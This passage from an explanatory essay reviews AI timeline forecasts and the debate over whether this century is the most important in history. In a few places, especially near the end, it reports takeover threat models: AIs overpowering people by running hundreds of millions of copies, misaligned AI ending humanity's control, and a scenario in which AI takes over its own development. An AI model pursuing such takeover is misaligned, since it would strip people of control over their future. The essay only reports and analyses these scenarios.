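| Evolution | All our ancestors' brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The weights add up to 90% because Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so even the short-horizon anchor was about a billion times higher.

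Cotra assumed that three trends would close the gap. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. After 2025, developers would double their spending on the largest training run every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

Karnofsky puts the 2021 cost of training a model ten times the size of a brain on the hardest tasks at about a million trillion dollars. If a developer could one day spend a trillion, the cost would still have to fall a millionfold, which takes about 20 halvings. If algorithms and chips each halve the cost every two and a half years, together they halve it every 15 months, and the run becomes affordable after about 25 years.

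Cotra's full calculation, with all the anchors and their uncertainty, gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked for comments and warned that the specific estimates were "very much in flux."

### Why Karnofsky used the method to set bounds

Karnofsky's dates are later than Cotra's, although he thought her report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive. He says he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, which on most subjects would mean he gave it a 60–65% chance. He lowered the figure to 50% because he accepts that such a large claim carries some burden of proof.

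He also agreed with most criticisms of the method. Its forecasts assume that someone trains a single model by brute force and that computation is the only real obstacle, and he thought both assumptions were probably false. Researchers might lack the right training data, or find an algorithm that needs far less computation. He therefore denied that the report estimates the most likely year in the way a climate model estimates the most likely temperature. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he used it to decide which probabilities he could understand someone holding. These ranged from 25% to 75% for transformative AI by 2060, and from 10% to 50% by 2036.

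The case for 2060 is that by then developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems, roughly the time between the Apple IIe computer and his essay. By 2100, they could afford as many operations as all animals in history have performed, which he thinks should be enough to rediscover whatever is special about human brains.

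Evolution is a less secure upper limit than it sounds, because Cotra's figure counts only the computation done in animals' brains. Rerunning evolution would also mean simulating their environment, including weather, food and predators, which could take far more computation. The method gives some reason to think that AI won't take longer than a certain time, but hardly any reason to think that it can't come sooner, since a clever shortcut could need less computation than every anchor except perhaps the lowest.

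### Researchers' opinions and a forecast from ignorance

Karnofsky also cited a survey of AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers of the 352 researchers who replied gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061. Karnofsky read their answers as about a 20% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, close to his own forecast.

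Some of those researchers were asked instead when machines could do every occupation, and they answered 122 years. The two questions are similar, since a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The 77-year gap between the answers suggests that most researchers had no settled view, so the survey's agreement with Karnofsky is little evidence for his forecast.

In a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors, Tom Davidson deliberately ignored what is known about how AI works. He treated human-level AI as something people had been trying and failing to build since 1956, when the field got its name. Laplace's rule of succession says that after $n$ failures in a row, the chance of success on the next try is $1/(n+2)$. If each year is one try, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of success was 1 in 66 for 2021 and about 20% by 2036.

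Laplace's rule of succession would have given researchers a 50% chance of building artificial general intelligence in their first year, so Davidson started from much lower odds. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, for instance, the chance by 2036 is about 4%. He also tried counting research effort or computation instead of years, which raises the estimates because both have grown quickly. His central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

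Karnofsky used these figures to argue that he didn't have an enormous burden of proof. Raising the probability from 20% by 2100 to two in three requires evidence about AI itself that multiplies the odds by eight, from 1:4 to 2:1. That is a modest requirement if one accepts that AI is the kind of field that eventually succeeds.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the method in a dialogue published in December 2021, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Others had used the method before. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would come in 2010, then revised the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

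Yudkowsky mainly objected that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He also thought Cotra's way of accounting for better algorithms made no sense. If better algorithms halve the necessary computation every few years, then someone in 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, which beat a top Go player ten years later, with only 8 to 16 times its computing power. Scott Alexander quotes the example in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay on the dispute. In 2006, researchers were only starting to work out how to train deep networks, and no amount of extra hardware would have made up for that.

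Karnofsky replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions about how AI would be developed that the report doesn't make. The Go example does show that computation can't make up for a missing idea. But Cotra was betting that the main ideas already existed by 2020, and a similar bet in 2006 would have been wrong for reasons that may not apply to hers.

In February 2026, Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He finds that Cotra has mostly won this part of the argument, since progress has come from larger data centers and measurable gains in efficiency rather than from a new paradigm. Yudkowsky's broader argument has held up better. He said that if the existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find other methods first, so Cotra's date was too late either way.

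*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that Alexander was too easy on Cotra. It compares her method with ordinary guesswork about, say, the number of car dealerships in the United States. Someone who multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of about two, usually ends up off by a factor of less than five because the errors partly cancel out. This works only if the guesses have some connection to the truth. Over 90% of the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which have no obvious bearing on how people became intelligent, so the reply concludes that Cotra's other anchors deserve suspicion too.

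Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel each other out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. This answers the objection about nematodes, but the suspicion remains because the middle anchors also depend on Cotra's estimate that AI was about 300 times less efficient than a brain. In a comment that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, the reader David Schneider-Joseph noted that she based this largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Nearly all of these would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide very little evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

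Critics also complain that the inputs are so uncertain that you can get any date you like. Someone who replaced each number in Cotra's spreadsheet with one he found more accurate got a median of about 2030. He says that working with the spreadsheet changed his mind, rather than his existing view determining the numbers he chose, but the range of defensible answers is still very wide.

### How the inputs turned out

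In 2021 Karnofsky wrote that AI models were "not yet even 1% as big as human brains." He was comparing a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, with a brain's synapses, of which there are about 100 trillion. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 0.2% as many. His statement was true only because he excluded mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Google had already built one with 1.6 trillion parameters.

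He expected models about the size of a human brain "in the coming decade or so." Five years later, developers aren't close. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest models of public size that don't use a mixture of experts, has 405 billion parameters, or 0.4% of the size of a human brain. The largest developers no longer disclose their models' sizes, but mixture-of-experts models with one or two trillion parameters would reach only 1% or 2%.

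Karnofsky suggested that if AI models turned out to be more capable than animals of similar size, Cotra had probably overestimated how large a transformative model has to be. Llama 3.1 has fewer than half as many parameters as a mouse has synapses, yet it can write working computer programs. Either a transformative model can be much smaller than a brain, or parameters and synapses aren't comparable. Both possibilities count against the assumption that the model must be ten times larger than a human brain.

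The trends in spending and algorithms are easier to check. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation, the number of operations in the largest training runs multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. He reports that it grew 10.7-fold a year, because the number of operations grew 3.6-fold and efficiency grew threefold.

The forecasts were nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, but they didn't account for longer training runs. By far the largest error was in algorithms, which Cotra had expected to improve by only about 30% a year.

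She had told readers that this was the part of the report she'd worked on least. Her main source measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She forecast slower progress because she expected a system that could do everything to be harder to improve. Later research found instead that easy tasks like AlexNet's have few improvements left and that algorithms improve faster on hard ones.

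*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three newer estimates of the halving time for language models, all between six and eight months. But another analysis, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, estimated a far higher rate of progress in matching what older models could do. A commenter objected that this result depended on a few models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of computation to make up for poor algorithms.

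Going from GPT-3 to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires a 300-billion-fold increase in effective computation. By a rough calculation, that would take about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 11 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting this error therefore brings the date forward from 2041 to 2031, without changing any assumptions about brains. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

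Davidson built on her work in 2023 with *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which adds the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. Alexander says this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model, replacing the original growth rate of 2.5-fold a year with the actual rate of 12-fold. The model's original date for AI that could do all the work in the economy was 2040.

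Crox updated the growth rates, which alone moved the date to late 2034. He also estimated that AI from late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which implies that full automation needs several thousand times less computation than Davidson had thought. With both changes, and some allowance for slower growth later, he got an average of 2030 and a conservative case of 2035. Crox says the 2.5% figure could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

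He also argues that if transformative AI doesn't arrive by the early 2030s, it might take much longer than a few more years. Companies can't keep increasing their spending at this rate much past 2030, because each would then need hundreds of billions of dollars for the next generation of data centers. If transformative AI takes more computation than they can buy by then, progress toward it would slow.

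Cotra revised her own median to 2040 in 2022, only two years after the report, and gave a 35% chance by 2036.

### Later forecasts and what they are forecasts of

Most other forecasts have moved in the same direction, but few concern transformative AI. Grace's survey is the easiest to follow over time because it has kept the same question, about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Her group, AI Impacts, got a date of about 2060 in its 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 more recently. The separate question about occupations gave 2116 in 2023, so the answers to the two questions are still inconsistent.

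Many of the AI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus were written before the current boom, and their definitions reflect this. A "weakly general" AI has to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on the math section of the SAT, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, and learn an old Atari game. The "first general AI system" has to pass a harder Turing test and also assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The Metaculus dates for the two are about four years apart, partly because the second also depends on progress in robotics.

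In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey of economists, polled its expert panel on AGI. The poll's definition was demanding, requiring AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. They gave an 80% chance that it does, so the two answers together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

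The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder," which occurs when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In that update, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the scenario's forecasters had moved their dates later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland reversed this in early 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier again.

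| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | about 2060 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |
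| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |

The last row is consistent with the row above it, because someone could expect software engineers to be replaceable in 2028 and still think that law, medicine and management will take another 20 years. These forecasters disagree mainly about whether an Automated Coder would quickly lead to the automation of other work, which is again the question of the intelligence explosion.

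### METR's time horizons

Kokotajlo's group relied on measurements by METR, which collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. METR then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, from 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, a horizon of about 3.5 hours. In March, METR corrected a modeling choice, which lowered the later figures by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

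METR has few tasks that take a person more than a day or so. When a system succeeds at most of METR's tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any in the set. The estimate of that length then depends on the shape of the assumed curve and on a handful of results, so one or two extra successes can add many hours to it. Longer tasks would fix this, but somebody has to write them and pay experts to spend weeks doing them.

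Even a reliable estimate of a 16-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could replace a person for two working days. The system fails half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to check.

METR's measure is different from Cotra's horizon length, which is about how much experience an AI needs in training, but its results bear on a disagreement among the reviewers of her report. Some thought the long horizons were unnecessary because an AI could learn long tasks by learning short ones, as a model trained only to write a good next sentence might learn to write an essay. Systems that began by learning to predict the next word can now do programming tasks that take people hours, which supports those reviewers. Alexander uses METR's results to rule out the short end of Cotra's range, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds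 and still isn't transformative. He also thinks AI is unlikely to need the long end, because most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do.

### What Karnofsky anticipated and what he missed

Karnofsky was right to expect a lot from larger neural networks. In 2021 many people thought these would only get better at imitating people, without reasoning, and he answered that "true understanding" might just be what very good pattern recognition looks like. He also said that useful AI could attract investment, which would pay for better AI and attract more investment, and that this cycle could make progress faster than Cotra's report implied.

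Karnofsky was wrong about the route to PASTA. He guessed that narrow systems for tasks such as voice recognition, translation and search would spread through the economy and gradually broaden until some combination of them could automate research. Instead, general language models came first, and companies then adapted them to particular jobs. He had noticed that GPT-3 sounded like a person talking without thinking very hard, but he used this to check Cotra's estimates of model size and did not take it as a sign of where PASTA would come from.

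He also didn't foresee what happened when developers taught language models to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. Cotra's anchors cover only the computation used in training, not the computation used to answer questions. *Contra Alexander's half-defence* calls this exactly the kind of change that Yudkowsky warned about, while a commenter there replies that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't keep progress going for long. Alexander thinks the change is too small to explain much of the error in Cotra's dates. On his figures he is probably right, since faster algorithms alone account for most of the error.

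Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so Karnofsky's probabilities can't be scored yet, and its arrival in 2033 wouldn't refute a forecast of "more than 10%" by 2036. But he also said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%. He based that limit on the amount of computation that long tasks might need and on his view that 15 years was too short to solve the other problems. Much less of that reasoning has held up than of his case for 2060.

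## The objection that no century is likely to be the most important

One objection has little to do with AI and would remain even if the date of transformative AI were reliably known. At most one century can be the most important, and there may be millions of centuries, so the chance that it is ours looks tiny before anyone examines the evidence.

MacAskill, who helped found the effective altruism movement, worked out the objection in detail. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he noted that many longtermists (people who think the main effects of our actions lie in the very distant future) would put the chance that we live at the most influential time ever above 30%. He saw no obvious reason why people should hold both beliefs. He later called the post's argument about probabilities "very poorly stated" and rewrote it for a book in honor of Derek Parfit.

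### What MacAskill means by influence

*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill 2020) defines the influence of a time as the expected good done by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. MacAskill chose this definition to help decide whether altruists should give now or later. At a 5% real return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return beats economic growth by one percentage point, its share of the world economy also grows about sevenfold. Someone who gives all their money away today therefore needs a reason to think today's opportunities are unusually good.

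Influence depends partly on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time without being influential. We could be in the same position if we don't understand AI well enough to make it safer.

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, in a civilization that will one day spread to the stars. He describes two views that could support it. On the "time of perils" view, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has recently gained the power to destroy itself and will be much safer in a few centuries, once it has become wiser or settled other planets. On the "value lock-in" view, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a coming technology, probably AI, will make it possible to lock in values. Karnofsky's case draws on both views, but his claim about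 the galaxy depends on lock-in.

### The argument from a low prior

With no evidence about how funny someone in Scotland is, the chance that they are among its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill applies the same rule to influence. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a given person's chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. If people settle even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion future people, and the chance falls to one in a million trillion.

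Karnofsky's claim is about centuries, which makes the sum easier. If civilization lasts a billion years, it has 10 million centuries, so a uniform prior gives each of them a chance of one in 10 million. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence $E$ it takes to make a claim $H$ likely from there:

$$\frac{P(H|E)}{P(\text{not }H|E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E|H)}{P(E|\text{not }H)}$$

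The last fraction is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A footnote in MacAskill's chapter mistakenly defines it as the left side of the equation. A probability of 20%, a round figure from Karnofsky's range of 15–30%, gives odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Dividing by prior odds of one in 10 million gives a Bayes factor of 2.5 million.

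MacAskill says that a randomized trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for publishing a result, has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. It would take 14 independent, positive trials of this kind for the combined Bayes factor to pass 2.5 million. The case that this century is the hinge of history consists of informal arguments about future events, and he doesn't see why those should count for much more than one good trial.

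Very large Bayes factors are common, though. The chance of getting any exact order from a shuffled deck is about one in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet you believe the order you see as soon as you lay out the cards. MacAskill accepts this, but he thinks the hinge claim is more like finding the cards in perfect order, suit by suit, which would make you suspect that nobody had shuffled them. Likewise, bad reasoning is a very ordinary explanation for why people conclude that they live at the most important time ever.

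If thoughtful people in one of every 100 unimportant centuries would find equally convincing reasons to think theirs was the most important, those reasons have a Bayes factor of at most 100. They would raise the probability from one in 10 million to at most one in 100,000. For the probability to reach 20%, people would have to make this mistake in at most one of every 2.5 million unimportant centuries.

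MacAskill gives an early example of someone overrating the importance of their own time. Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, urged him to conquer the rest of China because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages." People notice what is happening around them more easily than what happened long ago or hasn't happened yet. MacAskill also admits that people like him, who want the world to take extinction more seriously, have a motive to overstate the danger. Freddie deBoer's *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, a popular version of the argument, says our psychology gives us every reason to overrate our own time.

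### How low the prior should be

In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought we live at the hinge of history because our survival is in doubt. MacAskill's version assumes that people survive and spread to the stars, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

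Dropping that assumption changes the prior enormously. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that there are 10 million centuries to come. If this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential one left, so the prior that it is the most influential one left is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 10^{-7}$, or just over 10%. In general, the prior is the average of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of centuries or people to come. Dividing 1 by the average of $N$ would give only about one in 9 million here. Mogensen's own version counts people, and in it a 10% chance that the present generation is the last raises MacAskill's smallest figure by at least 13 orders of magnitude.

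Mogensen's mathematics is correct, but almost all of the 10% comes from the scenario in which humanity ends. This supports Karnofsky's claim about humanity, since losing control to misaligned AI would be such an ending, but not his claim about the galaxy, which requires a long future.

Other replies give early centuries more weight than later ones. If every century has a one in 1,000 chance of bringing extinction or lock-in, then ours has that chance of being the decisive one, however long civilization might otherwise have lasted. Nobody knows the real figure, so Toby Ord suggested using a Jeffreys prior, a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. After $n$ centuries without the event, this prior gives a $1/(2n+2)$ chance that it will happen in the next century.

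MacAskill replies that the answer depends too much on whom you count. Karnofsky says humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on how one defines them. Ord's prior gives a chance of about one in 1,000 for 500 centuries and about one in 100,000 for 50,000. MacAskill adds that this prior would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past. It gives only about a 2.5% chance of getting through 500 centuries without the event. He also sees no reason to treat "most influential" differently from "funniest." That comparison is weak, because a person who locks in a civilization's values prevents later people from having as much influence, while a funny person doesn't stop anyone else from being funnier.

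A uniform prior also gives odds of one in 10 million to many well-known facts, such as that the twentieth century produced the first electronic computer, the first nuclear weapon and the first human landing on the moon. People believe these facts despite the tiny prior because historical records are extremely strong evidence. We have no such records for the year 3000, so we can't check whether its people have more influence than we do.

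### Whether influence keeps rising

MacAskill's other argument doesn't depend on priors. He thinks a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to do good would have done more by passing their money on to us. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms, couldn't have done anything about an asteroid, and thought slavery and torture were natural. Even in 1970, people didn't know about nuclear winter and could do little about the risks of AI. If influence has risen because knowledge has, and knowledge will keep growing, our descendants should have more influence than we do.

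Mogensen points out that this argument implies we are the most influential people so far, which is unlikely by MacAskill's own method. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential is at most one in 100,000.

He also thinks MacAskill never draws a clear line between spending and investing. MacAskill says using your time to recruit more altruists is investment, but he counts shaping a society's values in 1600 as a possible case of direct influence. The natural definition of investment is using resources now for a payoff in the distant future, but that describes everything a longtermist wants to do, so there would be no choice between spending and investing.

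Even with a clear definition, rising influence wouldn't show that people should save. If investing has become more valuable at the same rate as spending, the two have stayed equally good, and the trend gives no reason to prefer either. The choice depends on the difference between them at each time, and MacAskill doesn't compare the two for the periods he discusses.

The trend also stops if AI locks in a civilization's values or ends it. After a lock-in, people might know far more than we do but be unable to change anything. So the inductive argument works only if lock-in isn't coming soon, and Karnofsky and MacAskill disagree about whether it is.

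### The time of perils

MacAskill notes that the time of perils has to be temporary for the argument to work. If extinction risk stays high, humanity's future is probably short, and preventing one disaster achieves little. The philosopher David Thorstad has made this a central criticism of longtermism.

Reducing existential risk this century is worth far more if the danger will later pass. Suppose the risk stays forever at one in six per century, Ord's figure for this century. Humanity would then survive about five more centuries on average, and halving the risk for this century alone would add an average of half a century. If the risk instead fell to zero after this century and civilization then lasted 10 million centuries, the same reduction would add about 830,000 centuries on average.

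Settling other planets might not end the period of high risk. AI is the largest risk on Ord's list, and MacAskill thinks a hostile superintelligence that could kill everyone in one planetary system could do the same in two without much more difficulty. Settlement would clearly reduce the risk from an asteroid collision, but that risk is only about one in 100 million a year.

A better answer is that the AI that creates the danger could also end it, because a stable civilization that AI helps to protect might face very little risk for a very long time. This answer depends on the same uncertain claims as the lock-in argument. Thorstad also rejects the singularity hypothesis, another name for the intelligence explosion. He thinks its defenders haven't supported the growth assumptions it relies on, and one of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. That disagreement depends on the returns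 to research effort, so a low prior can't settle it.

### Karnofsky's burden of proof

Karnofsky says visible facts about our time meet much of his burden of proof. Since humans built computers and explored the solar system within 10,000 years of the first civilizations, he finds it reasonable to expect a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within 100,000 years, or to give it a 10% chance within 10,000. Either estimate gives a particular century about a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for launching that civilization, which he says is still about 100 times too low for his conclusion.

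| What this century is compared with | Chance that it is this one | Bayes factor needed to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 million centuries of a billion-year civilization | 1 in 10 million | 2.5 million |
| The next 1,000 centuries, if the launch falls in them | 1 in 1,000 | 250 |
| The 82 centuries that growth of 2% a year could last, if the launch falls in them | 1 in 82 | 20 |
| The next 10 centuries only | 1 in 10 | 2.25 |

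MacAskill's chapter reaches almost the same conclusion. He thinks rapid growth is the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential. He says that even someone who gives only a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of very fast growth should give at least a 10% chance that it falls within our 10,000 years. Spread over 100 centuries, that is one in 1,000 for each century. So the two sides differ by a factor of about 250, rather than 2.5 million.

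The bottom row reflects a point Greg Lewis made in the comments on MacAskill's original post. Nobody can reliably send money a million years ahead, so a donor only needs to compare this century with the next ten or so. MacAskill replies that it is still unlikely that we, out of everyone in that period, can do the most good. But a factor of 2.25 is less than he allows for a single ordinary trial. The low prior therefore matters very little to the practical question, and his case for saving depends on the claim that influence keeps rising.

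### Which facts bear on AI

Karnofsky's facts don't all support the same conclusion. Humans may be at the start of a billion-year history, which makes it more likely that something decisive happens in the next thousand centuries, but this isn't evidence about AI. Neither is the limit on growth, which picks out a period of about 80 centuries but gives no reason to favor any one of them.

Another of his facts is that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because in any economy that keeps doubling, the latest doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. People in 2300 could say the same if growth continued, so the fact distinguishes our era from the age of farming but not from later centuries.

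*Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* uses a better measure, which counts each doubling equally, and finds that about 20% of all economic and technological progress has happened during deBoer's lifetime. Roodman's figures for world output are similar, showing about 15.5 doublings since 10,000 BC, three of them since 1965. MacAskill explains why this could matter for AI. When technology advances quickly, people go through possible inventions faster and are more likely to come across a critical one. That raises the chance of transformative AI, though by how much depends on how many inventions are left and how hard AI is to build.

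The fact that bears most directly on AI is that people started trying to build it only recently. Davidson used that short history to estimate a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100. Multiplying this by the probabilities of Karnofsky's two later steps, 50% each, gives 10% for the claim about humanity and 5% for the claim about the galaxy. Even the second figure is 50 times one in 1,000.

These two starting points conflict. Someone who thinks such AI has a 20% chance of arriving this century, and that this century has a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important, has to believe that if the AI arrives, there is at most a 0.5% chance that it makes this century the most important. MacAskill says that anyone who finds it hard to believe that we are among the most influential people ever has to reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence.

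Evidence about AI progress therefore can't settle the question alone. Proof that transformative AI will arrive by 2100 would replace the 20% with 100%, which would raise the 5% to 25% at most. That figure would still depend on the two 50% judgments, about what AI would do to the world and how long the effects would last. The evidence for those is much weaker than the evidence about AI's abilities.

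In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader asked how many more revolutions as large as AI might come before civilization reaches its final form. If there are ten, the chance that this century is the most important could fall about tenfold while the reasons to act now stay much the same. Another reader replied that later revolutions of that size were more likely than not, but that AI might speed everything up so much that many would happen in the same century. MacAskill would say that if a later time matters more, altruists should try to send it resources.

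Karnofsky's last defense is to question some forms of skepticism. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, so he distrusts any way of thinking that would reliably lead them to conclude they don't. This is a fair objection to someone who refuses to look at evidence, but it doesn't apply to MacAskill, whose method would lead him to accept the claim if the evidence were strong enough.

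### The 2023 critique

In 2023 a researcher who had read drafts of the series at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a harsh critique on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its main complaint was that Karnofsky never gives a test of importance for comparing centuries. He doesn't say what probability "could be the most important century" implies until well into the series, and his definition of the phrase already includes claims about what will happen this century. The critic thought this vagueness helps persuade people because each reader can fill in whichever version of the claim they find convincing. Many readers will agree that this could be the most important century, but far fewer would accept any single precise version of that claim.

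The complaint is partly right. Karnofsky separates two meanings of "most important" and judges a century's importance by how well people could deliberately influence the future, but he gives no method for comparing, say, this century with the next. MacAskill had to supply his own definition before he could argue about Parfit's claim, and Mogensen's reply shows that many gaps remained even then.

The critic also found the "burden of proof" argument muddled, because Karnofsky moves from "this is an unusual time" to "so unlikely things are less unlikely" without explaining why a century of fast growth is more likely to produce transformative AI. The critic added that if nobody can predict when transformative AI will arrive, it could come much later than Karnofsky expects as well as sooner. The first criticism is accurate for most of Karnofsky's facts, but not for the short history of AI research.

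The critic unfairly mocked the idea that Karnofsky had examined his thesis with "as much rigor as possible." A commenter found that Karnofsky had used the phrase to describe a habit of mind he developed at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, not the series. The critic answered that the paraphrase was fair, since Karnofsky goes on to say he invested a lot in examining the thesis. Another commenter, who had repeated the charge, corrected it. Someone else defended the series as blog posts for ordinary readers and asked the critic to address the strongest version of the argument. The reply was that anyone who wants others to accept a Bayes factor of 2.5 million should be the one to set out the case clearly.

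The critique's most general point comes from the economist Philip Trammell. Suppose an argument has ten steps and nine out of ten people accept each one. Only 35% of people will accept all ten. But when a skeptic names the step they reject, nine out of ten people will think the skeptic is wrong, so believers can feel they have answered everyone. Trammell concludes that widespread disbelief is some evidence against a long argument, even when each objection seems mistaken.

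Karnofsky's chain has only three probabilities, but each covers many steps. His 50% for humans losing their place, for example, depends on how completely AI automates research, whether robots follow, and whether AI systems do what their makers intend. Trammell's point is weaker when most skeptics haven't followed the argument far enough to reject a particular step, because their disbelief then mostly reflects how strange the conclusion sounds. It is stronger when the skeptics are people such as MacAskill and the economists in Karger's survey, who considered the relevant steps and still thought the conclusion unlikely.

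## How the argument was restated from 2023 to 2026

When Karnofsky wrote his series, he could describe PASTA only by what it would do, because nothing like it existed. Language models gave later writers something specific to argue about. Since 2023 they have mostly written about years or a decade instead of a century. They have also paid less attention to digital people, and they expect AI to automate AI research before other sciences. The newer versions of the argument are easier to test and in some ways more modest.

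### Karnofsky's later posts

In his guide to the AI posts on Cold Takes, Karnofsky still calls the series the core of his writing on AI. But he now says that extreme outcomes "within the century (or even within the decade)" are likely enough to take seriously, though he allows that they may be far off.

Most of the posts he added after the series are about misaligned AI. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argued that AIs could overpower people by outnumbering them, even without being smarter. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. In the series, he had described a population of copies mainly as a way to restart economic growth, but in the later posts he also described it as a possible army.

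In another post, Karnofsky says he thinks AI might not cause lasting mass unemployment before it makes this the most important century. People who lose one kind of work can move to another until AI can do nearly everything, and by then AI could probably do research too. If he is right, normal employment figures are poor evidence that nothing dramatic is about to happen.

Digital people became less prominent in the argument. The notes to Karnofsky's original interview about the series for 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice to people who want to do good, list mind uploading as a main topic. The topics listed for his 2025 interview there include the welfare of AI systems and people's relationships with them, but not mind uploading. He still asks whether minds that can be copied would have good lives, but he now asks this about the AIs that companies are building.

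Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the argument's new emphasis on automating AI research in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "we don't need to automate everything—just AI research." He expects automated AI research to produce superintelligence, which would then solve robotics, make leaps in other sciences within years, and set off an industrial boom.

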